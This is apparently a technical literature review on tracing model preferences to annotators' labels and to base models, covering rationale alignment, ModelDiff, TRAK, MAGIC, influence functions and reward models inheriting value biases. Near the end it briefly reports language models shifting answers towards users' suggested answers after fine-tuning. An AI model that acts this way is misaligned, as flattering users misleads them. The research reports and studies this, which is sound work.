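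*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested human rationales, the words people had marked, on six datasets by measuring how a model's prediction changed without those words and with only those words. The rationales often scored badly, and the results varied greatly between models and between labels. A low score for one group's rationales is therefore hard to interpret without comparing all the groups on the same model and the same label.

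Evidence conflicts about which method finds the words that models rely on. Brandl and Eberle found that masking the words models had listed themselves lowered the probability of the correct answer at least as fast as masking the words people had marked. Attribution scores did less well, partly because LRP often gave high scores to formatting markers, which no annotator could have marked. But *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that the words models listed were less faithful than those chosen by attribution scores.

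Brandl and Eberle used only texts that the models had classified correctly, while Fayyaz and colleagues also included misclassified texts and suggest that low accuracy may explain earlier inconclusive results. Until someone settles how to select examples, a claim about which annotators' words a model relies on is much stronger if it holds for both selections.

Even then, the claim would be about trained models. The 16 models in Jakobsen and colleagues' study learned from the same labels, so a pattern they share could come from the data. Attributing it to an algorithm would again require training a second algorithm on the same examples.

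### Changing the loss or the merged rationale

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) comes close to this by changing RoBERTa's loss. It groups HateXplain posts by the people they target, such as women or refugees, so its results don't show which annotators a model matches. It measures the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't require choosing a k but still tends to be higher when people mark more words.

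With the ordinary loss, the gap between the best and worst group was 0.058. Training the model to predict the marked words reduced it to 0.052, penalising internal representations that reveal the targeted group reduced it to 0.036, and doing both reduced it to 0.030. With SHAP instead of a gradient method, the gap fell from 0.049 to 0.020. So changing the loss can affect how evenly a model's attribution scores match human rationales. But the new losses also gave the model extra information, namely the marked words and the identity of the targeted group.

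These gaps may be inaccurate. For an ordinary BERT model, the paper reports a gap of 0.08, but its scores for the best and worst groups are 0.58 and 0.47, which differ by 0.11. Talukdar and colleagues also warn that the estimates for small groups are unreliable.

How researchers combine annotators' rationales also matters. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT models on HateXplain and on HateBRXplain, a dataset of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. Part of the loss pushed the models' attention towards the words annotators had marked. One version used only the words marked by a majority, while another weighted each word in proportion to how many annotators had marked it.

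One of their examples is a post that insults supporters of immigration. The first and third annotators called it hate speech, and the second called it offensive and also marked words such as "idiot" and "refugees". The paper lists everyone's words, so we can calculate the token-level F1 for each annotator:

| Annotator | Label | Model trained on majority words | Model trained on proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
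| First | hate speech | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Second | offensive | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Third | hate speech | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The first model also predicted "hate speech", and the second predicted "offensive". Merging the same annotations differently therefore changed which annotators' labels and marked words the model matched.

The researchers chose this example to illustrate the difference, but the overall results are less clear. Against the merged rationales in HateXplain, the F1 was 0.65 for majority training and either 0.68 or 0.47 for training on proportions, depending on the loss function. On the Brazilian comments, majority training did better, with an F1 of 0.75 compared with 0.66 for the better of the two alternatives. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be noise.

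They also measured overlap as the number of words two rationales share divided by the number of words in either. Overlap between annotators averaged 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in the Brazilian dataset, where the annotators were experts. Overlap between a model trained on majority words and one trained on proportions was 0.42 in HateXplain and 0.51 in the Brazilian dataset. When five people rated one model's explanations for forty English posts, they often disagreed about whether the highlighted words made sense.

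This experiment shows that models can learn to highlight the words particular annotators marked, but not which words an algorithm would favour without that training. The explanations are attention weights, which training can push towards the marked words while the output still depends on others. Deleting words would again be a better test of which ones the model relies on.

### Do annotators have stable reasons?

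An annotator may mark different words from other people on one sentence by chance. Three recent studies looked for consistent differences between annotators in their written explanations, which give more detail than marked words. All three used VariErr, a dataset in which four people judged whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither, and explained each answer in a sentence.

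*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such explanations into eight kinds of reasoning. It also compares four annotators on 115 shared items from a similar dataset, LiveNLI. One annotator drew on background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%.

Annotators who agreed on a label did not always agree on the reason for it. When all four LiveNLI annotators chose the same label, their kinds of reasoning had an average agreement of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they split two against two, it was 0.60. The difference was larger in VariErr, at 0.76 compared with 0.56. So labels can be a poor guide to people's reasons, though how poor depends on the dataset.

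Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a simple classifier could recognise the VariErr annotators. They turned each label and explanation into an embedding, then removed much of what the embedding shared with the text being judged. The classifier identified the right person 57% of the time from one explanation and 96% of the time from the average of fifty, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers trained and tested it on different texts, so it could not have succeeded by memorising what each person wrote about a particular text.

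This is good evidence that the four annotators had stable habits, and it suggests that ten rationales per person are too few to study them individually. But these may be habits of writing rather than of judgment, since the annotators also differed in the length of their explanations and in how often they used words like "might". Chen and colleagues removed the part of the signal that such features could predict, and the annotators were still recognisable. However, their method can remove only the effects of features that someone measured, and they interpret the remaining signal as a mixture of reasoning and writing style.

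They also trained small language models to imitate each annotator. Their method rewards a model for preferring that annotator's explanation to one another annotator wrote for the same text and label. With Qwen3-4B, a classifier that saw groups of outputs gave the intended annotator an average probability of 0.87. But the imitation was hard to recognise in a single explanation. A language model that saw one output at a time, along with all four human explanations for the same text, picked the intended annotator only 33% of the time.

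In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) report a much larger benefit from explanations. An earlier system that predicted each VariErr annotator's labels had an F1 of 70.5 out of 100. Two new systems that also generate explanations in the annotator's style scored 92.3 and 93.9. Sarumi and colleagues conclude that modelling explanations improves the predictions.

The design of the two systems makes this hard to accept. In the first, the part that writes explanations has no connection through which it could improve the classifier. In the second, the researchers freeze the classifier before they train the explainer. The text prompts used to train the first explainer contain the annotator's correct label, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the test prompts do too. If they do, the system could copy the answer. Rerunning the test without the correct labels in any prompt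 would show how much of the improvement is real.

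## Comparing two algorithms by the training examples they rely on

Named features and marked words can only reveal differences that somebody thought to list or mark. Shah and colleagues designed ModelDiff to compare two learning algorithms without such a list, by identifying which training examples each algorithm's predictions depend on. Annotators label the training examples, so this comparison could also show whose labels each algorithm relies on.

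### How ModelDiff works

The aim is to find a distinguishing transformation, which is an edit to the input that changes the score for some label by at least δ in models from one algorithm and by at most ε in models from the other, averaged over test inputs and training runs. Almost any two algorithms can be distinguished this way, for example by an invisible edit tuned to fool one of them. So Shah and colleagues also require the edit to add something that occurs naturally in the data and makes sense to people.

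They search for such edits with datamodels, their linear formulas for predicting a model's output on a test input from the examples in its training set:

predicted output = sum of the weights of the training examples in the subset

The researchers train each model on a random half of the data and estimate the datamodel's weights with a regression that pushes most of them to zero. Each weight corresponds to the same training example whichever algorithm is used, so datamodels can be compared between any two algorithms that use the same data, even a neural network and a decision tree.

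ModelDiff computes a datamodel for every test input under both algorithms, then proceeds as follows:

1. Normalise. Divide each datamodel by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), so that all of them have length 1.
2. Remove the shared component. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two algorithms' datamodels for a test input, the residual is θ₁ − (θ₁ · θ₂)θ₂, where θ₁ · θ₂ is the sum of the products of their matching weights.
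3. Find the main directions. Principal component analysis picks out the weighted combinations of training examples that account for most of the variation in the residuals.
4. Inspect the examples. For each direction, look at the test inputs whose residuals match it best and guess what they have in common.
5. Design an edit that adds this feature to other inputs.
6. Test it by measuring how much the edit changes the outputs of models from each algorithm.

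Before inspecting any examples, the researchers check that a direction explains much more of the variation in algorithm 1's datamodels than in algorithm 2's. If the datamodels were perfectly accurate, this gap would equal the difference in how strongly the two algorithms respond to reweighting the training examples along that direction. Swapping the algorithms' roles gives the features that algorithm 2 relies on more.

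### Spider webs, yellow patches and windows

Shah and colleagues tried this on three pairs of image classifiers. The first pair differed in whether training used randomly cropped and flipped copies of animal photographs. The second differed in whether the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, before it learned to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The third differed in learning rate and batch size, which control how noisy training is. The results below are averages over all test images and 500 models per algorithm.

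| What differed | Added to the images | Label | Change in confidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | spider web, 30% opacity | spider | +11 with, +1 without |
| Cropping and flipping | yellow polka dots, 30% opacity | salamander | +14 with, +2 without |
| Pretraining | yellow square, 40 pixels | landbird | +12 without, a decrease with |
| Pretraining | human face in the background | landbird | up to +4 with, no significant change without |
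| Training noise | window-like rectangles, 8 pixels | truck | +7 with low noise, +2 with high |
| Training noise | black-and-white patch, 6 pixels | dog | +14 with low noise, +9 with high |

Accuracy would have been a poor guide to these differences. Cropping and flipping raised accuracy from 81% to 89% but also made the models rely more on spider webs. Pretraining removed one shortcut (yellow) and introduced another (faces). The black-and-white patch is the weakest example of a difference, since it affected both algorithms a good deal.

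The method also works where the two algorithms give the same answers. When the researchers kept only the test images on which both algorithms usually made the same prediction, five of the six directions barely changed, with cosine similarities to the originals of at least 0.977. The direction for faces changed more, with a similarity of 0.74. Conflict cases can't reveal these differences because they require the models to give different answers.

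A person still has to name the feature, and in these studies people did so by looking at the images and guessing. The researchers also tried CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the two groups of bird photographs. It matched one group with "yellow", "canary" and "lemon" and the other with "florists", "florist" and "faces", so a person still had to decide whether the second group's feature was florists or faces.

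Testing the edit reveals a wrong guess about the feature, but it may not reveal that the feature's name is too narrow. The spider-web edit shows that the models respond to a web pattern, but they might respond to any mesh of fine lines. Adding a fishing net to the images would help test this. The choice of name matters more with comments. If ModelDiff singled out comments in which people use a slur for their own group, one researcher might call the feature "slurs" and another "in-group speech". Each name would lead to a different edit, and perhaps to a different view of which annotators the algorithm neglects.

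### TRAK and the cost of the weights

Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 models per algorithm for the comparison on animal photographs and 50,000 per algorithm for each of the other two. On the bird photographs, 5,000 models per algorithm gave nearly the same datamodels, but that is still 10,000 training runs for one comparison. If each run meant fine-tuning a language model for an hour, a single processor would need more than a year.

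*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by a factor of about 100. It treats a trained network's output as if it changed in proportion to small changes in the network's weights. Under this approximation, the network behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to each weight. For logistic regression, a standard formula estimates the effect of leaving out one training example. TRAK compresses the gradients with a random projection to make the formula practical to compute, averages the results over models trained on random subsets of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

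Park and colleagues used TRAK to repeat the comparison of models trained with and without cropping and flipping, and recovered similar features. Individual TRAK scores matched datamodel weights much less closely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, scores based on 100 models had an average correlation of 0.26 with the weights, compared with 0.03 or less for older methods such as influence functions. The features were probably still similar because each direction combines many weights, so errors in individual weights partly cancel. Errors might also partly cancel in totals for each annotator, but only if they are unrelated to who supplied the label.

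### How accurate attribution is for language models

The usual measure of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain a model on random subsets of the data and record each retrained model's output for a test input. They also add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these totals and the recorded outputs, so a score of 1 means the totals put the outputs in exactly the right order. A version of TRAK that used 100 models scored 0.355 on CIFAR-10 when each subset contained half of the data.

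*MAGIC* reports much higher scores. Its method works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how the output would change if the weight of each training example changed slightly. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the data, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small Google language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods, including TRAK, reached at most about 0.25 on the images and did no better than chance on Gemma. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library of attribution methods, tested MAGIC on GPT-2 with 400 retrained models and reports scores comparable to the original ones.

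These figures are for one training run with its random choices fixed. To describe an algorithm, a researcher would average the results over several seeds. MAGIC also only works if small changes to the data have smooth effects on training. Ordinary training often isn't smooth in this way, and making it smoother could change the preference the researcher wants to measure.

MAGIC also takes a lot of compute when there are many test inputs, because each one requires about as much as three to five training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one backward pass can handle a weighted sum of many outputs as easily as a single output. They use a few well-chosen sums to estimate the influence of every training example on every test input. Their two methods did better than the available alternatives on an image classifier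 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Methods that need less computation often disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods use gradients, the model's internal activity, the similarity of text embeddings or the number of shared words. They agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples when they used the same kind of information, and little otherwise. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts, and found that no single method was best at all three.

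Some of these methods are unsuitable for comparing algorithms. Scores based on shared words or an outside model's embeddings depend only on the texts, so they are the same whichever algorithm did the training. They can also miss the examples that most affected the model. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, a language model had learned facts from short passages. Removing the passages with the highest TRAK scores and retraining lowered its accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 12% for removing the passages that stated the facts and 10% for removing those with the most similar wording.

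### Adding up the weights of Ana's and Ben's labels

A researcher could connect ModelDiff to annotator data by adding up the weights of each annotator's labels and comparing the totals between algorithms. No published study appears to have done this.

Suppose a test comment contains both a swear word and an attack, and both algorithms call it harmful. Four training examples affect the score for "harmful": two comments that Ana labelled harmful, then two others that Ben labelled harmful. The weights are

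algorithm 1: (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)

algorithm 2: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

Both lists already have length 1. Multiplying the matching weights and adding the products gives 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.8, so the shared component is 0.8 times algorithm 2's weights, or 0.4 for every label. Subtracting it from algorithm 1's weights leaves

residual: (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3)

The totals are +0.6 for Ana and −0.6 for Ben. Compared with algorithm 2, algorithm 1 relies more on Ana's labels and less on Ben's, although both algorithms give the same answer. Despite his negative total, each of Ben's labels raises algorithm 1's score by 0.1, less than it would if algorithm 1 relied on everyone equally.

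This leads to a prediction that retraining can test. The usual random halves include each label with 50% probability. Suppose the researcher instead includes each of Ana's labels with 75% probability and each of Ben's with 25%. Algorithm 1's average score should rise from 0.8 to 1.1 (0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.2), while algorithm 2's should stay at 1.0.

The size of a residual total is harder to interpret than its sign. Removing what algorithm 2 shares with algorithm 1 leaves a residual of (−0.06, −0.06, 0.42, 0.42), which totals −0.12 for Ana and +0.84 for Ben. Reporting the original totals as well is clearer. They are 1.4 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben under algorithm 1, and 1.0 for each under algorithm 2.

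### Whose labels and whose rule

An algorithm can follow Ana's rule on every conflict case without relying on her labels more than Ben's. Suppose Ana and Ben label the same comments and agree on all of them, as they did when the training data were underspecified. The training set then contains two identical copies of each example. If the model's input doesn't show who labeled each copy, the model can't rely on one copy more than the other, so Ana and Ben will have equal totals under every algorithm, apart from noise.

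If Ana and Ben label different comments, their totals can differ for reasons unrelated to their judgment. For example, Ana may have received longer comments, and algorithm 1 may rely more on long comments than algorithm 2 does. The researcher can avoid this by having both annotators label every comment, keeping their labels as separate training examples, and comparing the weights on comments where Ana and Ben disagree.

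Weights can also cancel out. If one of Ana's labels raises a score by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, her total is zero even though the model depends on both. Adding the absolute values of the weights avoids this, and Shah and colleagues do so when they trace a difference back to particular training images. But then small errors in the estimated weights add up too, and an annotator with thousands of labels will seem influential even if most of the true weights are zero.

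It may be better to attribute the preference itself to the training labels. A researcher can take the average "harmful" score on comments that swear without attacking anyone and subtract the average on comments that attack without swearing. A higher difference means the model leans more towards Ana's rule. Because the difference is a weighted sum of outputs, one backward pass with MAGIC gives every training label's contribution to it. Adding up the contributions of an annotator's labels predicts how much the difference would change without them. With five seeds for each of two algorithms, this would take about as much compute as 30 to 50 training runs.

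### Removing a whole annotator

The prediction is least reliable for annotators who supplied many labels. MAGIC's accuracy is nearly perfect when researchers remove 1% of the data, but it falls as they remove more, up to the 20% maximum they tested. In a pool of 18 people, the average annotator supplies almost 6% of the labels. The tests also removed examples at random, whereas one person's labels may all shift the model in the same direction.

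Adding up individual scores can also miss interactions between labels. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Suppose groups 1 and 2 are Ana's two labels and groups 3 and 4 are Ben's. By symmetry, every label has a Shapley value of 0.25, so the predicted output after removing any two labels is 0.5. But removing both of Ana's labels lowers the actual output to 0, while removing one of hers and one of Ben's leaves it at 1.

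With few annotators, it's simpler to retrain leaving out one annotator at a time. For 18 annotators, two algorithms and five seeds, this takes 180 training runs, plus ten with everyone included. A researcher could also fit a datamodel with one weight per annotator instead of one per label. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) similarly estimates a Shapley value for each person who contributed data to an image generator. But weights for whole annotators don't show which of their labels made the difference, so the researcher loses the examples needed to guess at a feature.

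### The closest published work

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, come closest to combining attribution with annotator data. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers, after changing 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. They then estimated how much each label increased the model's error on a separate set of pairs in which people had preferred a helpful, concise answer. These estimates identified the altered labels with an AUC of 0.80 (random guessing would give 0.5), compared with about 0.6 for methods based on distance or uncertainty. For labels altered to favour flattery, the AUC was 0.71.

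Min and colleagues also simulated an expert and a non-expert who weighted qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently. They estimated how each of the non-expert's labels affected the reward model's error on the expert's labels, then used the results to adjust the non-expert's weights. Agreement between the two rose by 15.8%. Attribution can therefore detect a difference between two annotators' rules, at least when the rules are simple formulas over the same scores. The study used only one learning algorithm and didn't total each annotator's influence, so it can't show whether another algorithm would have relied on the same labels.

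The results also depend on whose judgments serve as the standard. On the unaltered data, people judged 47 of the 100 most harmful labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. On disputed questions, a label that increases the error on someone else's judgments may just reflect a different view. *InfFeed* (2024) applies influence functions to subjective tasks and has annotators recheck labels that increase the error on the validation data, repeating this until none remain. If the validation labels come from a majority vote, this could pressure dissenters to change their answers.

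### Differences between algorithms only

ModelDiff can't show an absolute preference. If both algorithms had weights of (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the residual would be zero, even though both would rely mostly on Ana's comments. The original totals would reveal that reliance but not the reason for it. Ana's comments may resemble the test comment more closely, in which case almost any algorithm would rely on them.

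Normalising also hides how much an algorithm depends on the annotators. Weights of (0.07, 0.07, 0.01, 0.01) become (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) after the first step. A model that learned nearly everything in pretraining and wasn't influenced much by Ana or Ben could therefore look like one that strongly favours Ana. Reporting each datamodel's length before normalising would distinguish the two.

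## Tracing a reward model's preferences to its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and training it further on people's choices. Much of what the reward model knows was therefore learned before it was trained on those choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues asked whether this includes its preferences. They trained reward models on the same choices with the same settings, but started from different language models. Since the starting weights are part of the learning algorithm, this compares different algorithms on the same data.

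### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The method comes from an earlier paper by Christian, Kirk and colleagues, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They gave a reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model treats as single units. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them and Google's Gemma 2 about 256,000. This exhaustive token search gives a complete ranking, so researchers don't have to choose candidate answers in advance.

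Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave different rankings. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, followed by words like "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence for the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code for the Llama-based model.

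This was only one pair, and the statistical evidence from all ten reward models in the 2025 study was weak. The base model alone explained 27% of the variation in how similar the models' rankings were. But its effect was no longer clearly significant (p < 0.10) once the regression included the models' places on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. The effects of base model and leaderboard place are hard to separate because three of the four Gemma-based models placed above all six Llama-based ones.

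### Agency words and communion words

For the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues grouped words using dictionaries that psychologists use to analyse texts. One dictionary, the Big Two, lists words for agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). The researchers completed its stems, such as "win*", by hand because automatic completion would have added "winter". For each reward model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category.

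They used 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Of the ten public reward models, four were again based on Gemma and six on Llama. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

The reversal matters because the 2025 study found that reward models tend to score common words higher. If Llama-based models simply scored agency words highly whatever the question, they would have ranked them higher on both kinds of prompt. Results from a second dictionary, which covers five moral foundations, are less convincing. Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher as the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher, but only the difference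 for care reversed on the negative prompts. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher even as the worst thing, which is hard to interpret as approval of authority.

The difference between agency and communion had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the values were normally distributed, a randomly chosen value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The preference is also relative, since the ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based models included more communion words than agency words on average (3.67 and 2.33). The averages for Gemma-based models were 5 and 0.

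Ten models are also a small sample. There are only 210 ways to divide them into groups of four and six, so a test that shuffled whole models between the groups couldn't give a p-value below about 0.005. Some reported p-values are below 0.001, which suggests the tests counted different prompts to one model as separate observations.

### The implicit reward between two language models

If reward models inherit this split, it should already exist in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues first examined the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to Big Two nouns as answers. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned versions, which developers usually build reward models from, and the pretrained-only versions.

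They also described the difference between two language models as if it were a reward model. When developers fine-tune a language model to get high rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible result is then

new probability of answer y = old probability of y × exp(β × reward of y) / Z

where β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

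reward of y = (log new probability − log old probability) / β + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This works for almost any two models, including two that different companies trained separately. We can treat Llama as if it were a fine-tuned Gemma and calculate the reward that the fine-tuning would have needed. This is the implicit reward from Gemma to Llama.

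In practice, very rare tokens dominate the ranking. Suppose the models give these probabilities to two tokens:

| Token | Gemma | Llama | Difference in logs | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| stray code symbol | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | 0.000000003 |

The code symbol has the larger difference in logs, although neither model would ever give it as an answer. The researchers therefore multiply the difference by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's,

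weighted implicit reward = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

With the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" ranked first among the 85,517 tokens the actual models share, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark for bold text. The researchers then compared Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

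To test the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer positive prompts with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". On nine held-out prompts, the weighted implicit reward from the original model to the fine-tuned one ranked these ten words highest. Only the authority list scored above zero. A similar measure, weighted by the second model's probability alone, did equally well, but its ranking depends on which model comes first.

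This shows that the measure can detect a large change. The altered model answered every held-out prompt with one of the ten words, so anyone reading its answers would have noticed the difference. A harder test would make the authority words only slightly more likely. The check was also done on language models, so it doesn't validate the dictionary scores for reward models.

### Training reward models from different starting points

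Public reward models differ in size, developer and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 training steps, then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. Each step used 16 pairs, so the gap stopped narrowing before the models had gone through the whole dataset once. By the end, "choice" had risen and "neighbors" had fallen in the Gemma-based model's ranking, while "families" had risen and "accuracy" had fallen in the Llama-based model's.

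The gap was smaller in models trained on more data, and the researchers estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference. That was not enough for a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which they tested in a further experiment. It favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based model did. Its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training on Skywork, and persisted with the largest dataset.

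The gap was also large in two public reward models that other researchers had trained from Gemma and Llama on more than 630,000 pairs. Their loss included an extra term, a regulariser, that preserved the language model's ability to write text. It may also have preserved the inherited preferences, so we can't tell from these models whether 630,000 pairs would be enough to close the gap with an ordinary loss.

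The 100,000 figure may depend on the training method. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Updating all the weights might move the models further from their starting points and close the gap with fewer pairs.

They also don't report repeating any runs with different seeds. They say only that they fixed the random seeds for reproducibility, so the results for each combination of base model and dataset seem to come from one run. The direction of the gap is still fairly well supported, since it appears with both datasets and in the public models. The amount of data needed to close the gap is much less certain, because a single run at 106,000 pairs could have ended with a small gap by chance.

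### Later and related evidence

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two language models on each of two instruction datasets, repeating each combination with three random seeds. It measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, where equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to different decisions. Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups, was 0.10 when models were grouped by starting point and 0.03 when they were grouped by data, so even the better grouping was loose. Some biases also varied a lot between seeds.

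Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a lasting effect of the base model on how language models balance honesty and kindness. In one of their scenarios, a speaker thinks that a friend's cake deserves one star out of five, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options. The researchers fitted the choices with a formula that psychologists developed for polite speech:

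probability of a remark ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation))

Information is how well the listener could work out the true rating from the remark. Kindness is how good a rating the listener would infer. Self-presentation is how well the remark conveys the balance of information and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ describe the trade-off among the three, and α describes how consistently the model follows it.

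Models from Qwen and Llama were trained on two feedback datasets using DPO, which learns directly from comparisons between answers, and PPO, which learns from a reward model's scores. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The datasets shifted them in the expected directions, but the Qwen-based models kept a higher weight on information and a lower one on self-presentation than the Llama-based models.

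The one exception was PPO, under which all the models ended up projecting a similar balance between information and kindness. But the reward model for those runs was ArmoRM, which started from Llama 3. If reward models inherit preferences from their base models, PPO could pass some of Llama's preferences on to a model that started from Qwen.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a later study, is less informative on this point. It tested five reward models, including three that share a training pipeline but start from different Llama or Qwen models. All five had a length bias, and its direction and size varied with the architecture. The clearest contrast was between an older model that rewarded long answers and several newer ones that penalised them. Developers had trained the newer ones on data chosen to remove a preference for length, so this difference could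 come from the data.

Other biases appear mainly after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never changed their answers in response to misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer. In one series of models, the rate of these changes, measured on questions the model could answer, rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning sets the values a model expresses, and that later training on widely used preference datasets barely changes them. Preference data deliberately built with larger differences in values did override them.

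The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained started from instruction-tuned models, so they could have inherited preferences from instruction tuning too. The word probabilities show that Llama and Gemma already differed before instruction tuning, but not how much instruction tuning added to the difference.

### Is an inherited preference an inductive bias?

Llama and Gemma learned from different texts during pretraining. If a Llama-based reward model favours "freedom" because of Llama's pretraining texts, it learned this preference from data, but before reward-model training began. On this view, we should reserve the term "inductive bias" for what an architecture or optimiser favours regardless of the training texts.

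An inductive bias is relative to a particular dataset. Both reward models learned from the same preference pairs, so the pairs alone can't explain why the models differ. Relative to those pairs, the starting weights act like a prior in Bayesian statistics, which is what a person believes before seeing new evidence. A prior often comes from older evidence, but it still affects what the person concludes from the new evidence.

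A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is

a × number of agency words + c × number of communion words

In every training pair, the better answer has one more word of each kind, and the model is trained with squared error to score that answer 2 points higher. Any weights a and c that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, because the two word counts always differ by the same amount. A model that starts at a = 1 and c = 0 therefore ends at a = 1.5 and c = 0.5, while one that starts at a = 0 and c = 1 ends at a = 0.5 and c = 1.5. Training on more pairs of this kind would not reduce the difference between the two models.

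Narrowing the gap would require training pairs that separate the two kinds of word, such as two answers that differ only in their number of agency words. So the total number of preference pairs may matter less than how many bear on the disputed preference. One could test this by adding a few thousand human-labelled pairs of this kind and checking whether the gap shrinks more than it does with the same number of ordinary pairs.

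The reply seems right for a developer choosing a base model, provided that the claim specifies the dataset. The developer can reasonably say that training on Skywork from Llama's weights has an inductive bias towards agency, compared with training on it from Gemma's. But if the learning algorithm includes pretraining, the pretraining texts are part of the data, and the preference may just reflect those texts.

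The experiments also don't show that Llama's architecture favours agency, because Llama and Gemma differ in size, architecture, tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and weights. To separate these effects, a researcher could pretrain one architecture on two collections of text, with several seeds for each, and train a reward model from each resulting model. The cheese-preference experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* similarly changed only the documents that language models learned from before fine-tuning.

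### One-word answers and different tokenisers

People normally use reward models to score whole answers, and a preference between single words may not carry over to longer ones. Christian and colleagues (2025) also searched for longer high-scoring answers and found similar themes. But they covered few prompts, and many of the answers were ungrammatical strings such as "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

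Preferences measured on isolated tokens may not hold in longer text. Elle found that reward models scored isolated tokens found only in African American English above those found only in standard American English, but penalised dialect in longer passages of reasoning, by amounts that depended on the task and the model. A researcher could test agency and communion similarly, using pairs of equally good advice, one stressing independence and the other family ties.

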